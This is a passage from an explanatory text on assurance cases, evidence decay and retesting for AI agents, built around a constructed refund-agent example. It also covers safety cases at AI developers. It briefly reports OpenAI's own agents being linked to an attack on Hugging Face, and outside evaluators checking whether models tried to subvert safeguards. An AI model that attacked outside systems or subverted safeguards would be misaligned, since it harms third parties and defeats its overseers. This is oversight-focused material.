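The evidence for one refund may be split among the shop, the model's provider, the payment provider and the courier. They can combine their records only if they all use the same identifier for the transaction. In another of Zhao's examples, an email has no such identifier in the agent's log, and the approval server has lost its log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether the email was approved, although the other records still exist.

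Clocks on different systems can also disagree. For example, if the approval server records a permission at 10:02:11 and the mail system records the delivery at 10:02:15, the approval appears to come first. But if the approval server's clock was five seconds slow, the approval came one second after the email. The order is more certain if the mail system requires a signed approval before it sends anything.

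Two companies may also dispute what one told the other. *AUDITA* builds on PeerReview, an older system in which computers sign every message they exchange and witnesses check the logs. If a check finds a fault, the signatures show which computer was responsible, and a computer that behaved correctly can disprove a false accusation. With signed messages, the courier could not later deny having reported the kettle as undamaged, though its report could still have been wrong.

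Short retention periods can make a run impossible to reconstruct. If the model's provider deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer disputes a refund after 60, the shop can no longer get them. It has to arrange in advance for longer storage or for its own copy of the records it will need.

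## Assurance claims, their evidence and when they expire

A log records what the refund agent did. A manager deciding whether to leave the agent on needs a claim about what it will do, for example that it won't pay strangers. An assurance case connects such a claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the best-known kind, the safety case, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades.

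Besides the claim and the evidence, a case needs an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A doubt that could defeat the case is called a *defeater*. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, who developed a method for arguing by eliminating such doubts, distinguish three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a customer whose refund went to a stranger. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a test log that left out some tool calls. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, tests that included only genuine customers may give accurate results that show nothing about impostors.

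### A small case for rule R1

The constructed case below supports the claim "The refund agent issues no refund without a verified identity." It assumes the shop has built R1 into the refund tool, which rejects any call unless the identity tool has recorded a passed check. The case covers one version of the agent and one version of the policy, but not refunds that employees make by phone.

Test runs alone can't support a claim that begins with "no refund", because even 300 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of 1%. The argument therefore relies mainly on the tool.

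| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund by the agent goes through the refund tool | Only this tool has the payment password, and March's payments match its log one by one | The agent may have another way to give money away, such as store credit |
| The tool rejects every call without a passed check | A proof about the tool's code, and 40 test calls without a check, all rejected | The tool may accept a check that a different customer passed |
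| Anyone who passes the check is the real customer | Testers posed as customers 60 times and failed every time | Real impostors may know more than the testers did |

The shop can settle the doubt about store credit by checking the agent's list of tools, and the doubt about mixed-up customers with a test that puts two customers in one run. The doubt about impostors is harder to remove. Sixty failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 5%. At that rate, if one complaint in 500 comes from an impostor and the shop handles 200 complaints a day, it could pay an impostor about once every 50 days, or more often if real impostors are better than the testers.

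The whole case depends on those 60 attempts, which a reader impressed by the proof could easily overlook. The live monitor for R1 doesn't help either. It reads the same "check passed" entry as the refund tool, so when the identity check is wrong, both are wrong.

### From the hazard to the claim

Mirto and colleagues call the path from a hazard to a claim, which R5 illustrated earlier, a *traceability chain*. An engineer who changes one stage can follow it forwards to see which claims need another look. This is a constructed chain for R1:

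| Stage | Entry for the refund agent | How the link to the stage before can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A stranger with an order number collects a customer's refund | |
| Requirement | R1: an identity check passes before any refund | A stranger may pass the check |
| Test scenario | A customer demands the money before the check; the identity tool times out | The scenarios may leave out a way of breaking R1 |
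| Observed run | A trace with the result and time of each check | The trace may lack the result |
| Monitor | The state machine for R1 | It may look for an event that the log now records under another name |
| Intervention | The refund tool rejects the call and gives the reason | The agent may know another route to the money |
| Claim | The agent issues no refund without a verified identity | The claim may promise more than R1 does |

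The link between the hazard and the requirement is the weakest in the chain. Software can check much of the rest, but a person has to judge whether R1 prevents the hazard. The tests, the monitor and the intervention all use R1's definition of a passed check, so all three can show no fault when an impostor passes the check and receives a refund. The wording of the claim hides this problem, because "a verified identity" suggests a genuine customer. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the agent issues no refund without a check recorded as passed. It would be more honest to claim that and to argue separately for the quality of the identity check.

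The medical example that Mirto and colleagues use to illustrate their chain has a similar gap. The claim is that the agent gives medication advice only on evidence less than 60 minutes old. In their constructed run, the agent also fails to involve clinical staff when it should, which they note would happen even with fresh laboratory results. The advice could therefore be dangerous even if the claim were true of every run.

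### Evidence that expires without a failed test

An assurance case can lose its support even when every test on file passed. If the provider updates the model behind the refund agent, the 300 clean runs came from an agent that the shop no longer uses. Repeating them may not be enough, because the test suite can also be out of date. OpenAI's model for long-running tasks failed in ways that existing evaluations did not capture, and the company had to build new ones before it restored limited access.

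A changed tool is harder to notice. In another constructed example, the identity tool used to ask for a postcode and a date of birth, but after an update it returns "passed" if the postcode alone is right. The format of its reply hasn't changed. The proof about the refund tool still holds, and the shop's tests still pass because they use a simulated identity tool that behaves the old way. But the 60 impostor attempts no longer count as evidence.

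An agent's memory can also make an assurance claim false without anyone updating the system. Suppose the agent saves regular customers' answers to the identity questions so that they don't have to answer them again. A stranger then writes in under a regular customer's name, the agent fills in the saved answers, and the stranger passes the identity check. The release tests all started with an empty memory, so they could not have revealed this problem.

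A new policy can change the verdict on completed runs. If the shop tightens R5 from 60 minutes to 30, a refund based on 45-minute-old data becomes a violation. The old test will keep passing until someone updates its limit.

Mirto and colleagues call this *evidence decay*. They want each claim to state which changes or warning signs are enough to make it expire, and how much the team must then retest. They find that existing research offers many ways to detect a change but little guidance on when a change requires action. A team's dashboard can therefore show that a tool has been updated while its assurance case still relies on the old version.

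The simplest expiry condition compares versions. Let $D(e)$ be the set of components on which a piece of evidence $e$ depends, $v_0(d)$ the version of component $d$ when the shop collected the evidence at time $t_0$, and $v_t(d)$ its version now. The evidence is current if

$$v_t(d) = v_0(d) \ \text{ for every } d \in D(e) \quad \text{and} \quad t - t_0 \le L_e$$

The maximum age $L_e$ accounts for changes that have no version number, such as a new fraud tactic. The shop can start its list of components with those that Rhodes and Kang record for replaying a run, which include the versions of the model, policy, memory and tool descriptions.

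The condition shows why some evidence lasts longer than the rest. The proof that the refund tool rejects unverified calls depends on the tool's code, so a new model doesn't affect it, while the 300 clean runs depend on everything, including the model. A rule that the shop builds into a tool therefore takes less work to keep validated, and it is also harder to break.

Memory doesn't fit the condition well because it changes with every note, so a strict comparison would invalidate the evidence after almost every complaint. The shop could accept small changes and rely on the weekly test complaints it already uses to detect drift, but it would still have to judge how much change is small enough.

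When an assurance claim expires, past refunds don't become wrong, but the shop no longer has current grounds for trusting the agent's next one. Rhodes and Kang draw a similar distinction between whether an action was valid when the agent took it and whether others should still accept its certificate, which may be active, suspended or revoked. If the shop withdraws the agent's permission on Tuesday, Monday's refunds remain properly authorised. A newly discovered flaw is more serious. If the identity check has always accepted postcodes from a leaked database, the evidence was never good, and the shop has to review old refunds.

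### How old the data may be

Age also matters within a single run. Mirto and colleagues define the *evidence freshness interval* (EFI) as the time between a source's own timestamp and the decision that uses the source:

$$\text{EFI} = t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{source}}$$

Suppose the order record dates from 10:00 and the agent proposes a refund at 11:45. The record is 105 minutes old, which exceeds R5's limit of 60, so the software blocks the refund until the agent has fetched a new copy. If the software instead measured age from the time of retrieval, a 10:00 copy that the agent got from a cache at 11:44 would count as one minute old, and the refund would go through.

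Fresh data can still be wrong. Suppose an employee refunded the order by phone at 11:00, but the phone system only passes on refunds at night. The agent's new copy, from 11:46, shows no refund, so the agent pays again, using data that are seconds old. Old data can also be correct, since the price of a kettle bought in March doesn't change in April. Mirto and colleagues therefore say the limit has to depend on the claim. For the refund agent, this could mean a strict limit for the refund history and none for the purchase price.

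A shop could calculate a limit for R5 instead of simply choosing 60 minutes. Suppose that in any given hour, employees refund one open order in 2,000 by phone and the refund appears in the record at once. A copy that is $a$ hours old then misses such a refund with a probability of about $a/2000$. If the shop issues 6,000 refunds a month and can tolerate one double refund a month from this cause, it needs

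$$\frac{a}{2000} \le \frac{1}{6000}$$

which gives a limit of a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. The calculation makes the cautious assumption that every refund uses data as old as the limit allows.

### What to test again

Repeating every test after every change is safe but expensive, and a team that finds it too expensive will start skipping tests. This constructed table lists the tests that each kind of change requires.

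| Change | Evidence that expires | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Clean runs and results on recovery after a block | A fresh sample of ordinary complaints, all saved counterexamples, and a new search for failures |
| Changed tool | Tests of that tool and runs that used it | Contract tests against the real tool, fault injection, and for the identity tool the impostor attempts |
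| Accumulated memory | Runs that started with an empty memory | A fixed set of complaints with a copy of the current memory |
| New policy | Verdicts under the old rule | Example runs on both sides of the new limit, and new runs in which the agent has to act differently |
| New monitor or alarm threshold | Its rates of misses and false alarms | Recorded runs that people have already judged |
| Different customers or a new product | The estimated failure rate | A new random sample of complaints |
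| Another agent or another way to pay | The step "every refund goes through the refund tool" | A search for new routes to the money, and runs with both agents at once |

After a policy change, the shop can't rely only on checking old recordings against the new rule, because the agent may behave differently once it has the new instructions.

The table also depends on the shop knowing what has changed. Commercial providers can alter a hosted model without telling their customers, and new kinds of fraud appear without warning. The weekly set of test complaints and the maximum age $L_e$ are meant for changes the shop doesn't know about.

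### What official bodies ask for

US medical regulation has a formal version of such a table. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests and acceptance criteria for each, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. These plans suit model updates and retrained classifiers, but they suit an agent's memory badly because nobody can describe in advance what the agent will write down.

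The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. The refund agent probably isn't one, but a bank's agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would be.

| Text | Legal force | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law | Automatic logs, effective human oversight, and monitoring after the system is on the market |
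| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Binding now | Documentation and surveillance after sale |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, but guidance doesn't bind manufacturers; an authorised plan sets the terms for later changes | Planned changes, test protocol, impact assessment |
| FDA guidance on the lifecycle of AI-enabled device software | Non-binding draft | Evidence from the device's whole lifecycle |
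| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | No new duties; existing rules on supervision and records continue to bind | Supervision, records, testing and monitoring of agents |

According to Rhodes and Kang, the 9 December 2025 report by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, was the first to address agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They match the checks in their own system to FINRA's rules on supervision and record-keeping, but this is their own interpretation and doesn't imply FINRA's approval.

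These texts are fairly clear about what kinds of evidence they require but much vaguer about how to produce it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act specifies which fields to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, so the bank would have to decide for itself whether to log the arguments of each tool call.

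The Act requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and that they stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. It sets no limit on how many bad decisions a reviewer may miss. After the system goes on the market, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes the provider planned and documented at the start. It is unclear whether 40 notes in an agent's memory amount to a substantial modification.

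Mirto and colleagues similarly find that the medical rules make traceability and change control explicit expectations but give little guidance on how to combine runs, overrides, retesting and monitor outputs into something a reviewer can assess. They also cite a review of 49 healthcare agents in which almost none could detect drift, so practice is not far ahead of the rules. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a law that had prescribed the test methods of 2024 would already be out of date. But companies then have to choose and justify their own methods, and regulators have to judge those justifications case by case.

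### Safety cases at AI developers

The companies that build the underlying models have started to adopt the same idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on those models, such as the shop. A developer's safety case can't replace the shop's own, because the developer knows nothing about the shop's refund tool or identity check.

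On 28 September 2026, two months after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

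*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, gives more detail. The documentation has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team writes a *dissent report*, identifying weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect at once. This provision is an expiry condition of the kind Mirto and colleagues ask for, with a required action attached.

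The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fills part of this gap. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on closed environments without live internet access. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product. Evidence from one stage therefore can't simply carry over to the next. For example, a test showing that a model couldn't reach the internet doesn't show how it will use the internet once it has access.

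In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want all companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a defined capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds, so a company could decide for itself when it has to present a safety case.

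### When the case becomes paperwork

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, and anyone who looks only for supporting evidence will find some. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, made this objection in 2011 and recommended looking for ways a system is *unsafe*. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the work as a paper exercise.

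According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and wrote in October 2026 that its rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He blames the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson recommends the layered protection used at nuclear plants and busy airports. Nuclear operators also write safety cases, so his criticism applies to writing them without a safety culture, not to safety cases themselves.

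One reply to the objection is to assign someone to search for defeaters. An employee asked whether R1 holds will look at the tests and say yes, but if the shop asks her how she would get a stranger's refund, she may discover that the agent fills in the identity questions from its notes. The case should then list each doubt she raised and state whether the shop has answered it, accepted the risk or left it open. OpenAI's dissent report follows this approach, but its author works on the same team, and the listed leaders with a veto are all executives. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on the blog thezvi, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. The post welcomes the guidelines but raises a concern that they tend to list risks one by one, and it questions whether following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

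Outside reviewers have less to lose by finding a problem. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from within the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Claims like these are useful because one clear counterexample can disprove them.

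The reviewers' independence has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how such restrictions affect its conclusions. The blog describes the arrangement as worthwhile but weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The Nimrod is a warning here too, because Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser on its safety case.

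A process is more credible if it sometimes ends in a refusal. OpenAI has paused training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost to itself. But it cancelled that release because of poor results in internal tests, at about the time it published the guidelines, so the decision doesn't show that a written case would have stopped the model.

A company can also test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of its assurance case and counting how many they find, as programmers have long done with software. Suppose the shop inserts ten false statements, and the reviewers find six of them along with six real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, the case had about ten real flaws, and about four remain. This estimate is rough, because with only ten planted errors the reviewers' true detection rate could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The planted errors also have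 to be subtle, because reviewers who catch ten obvious ones may still miss an identity check that accepts strangers.
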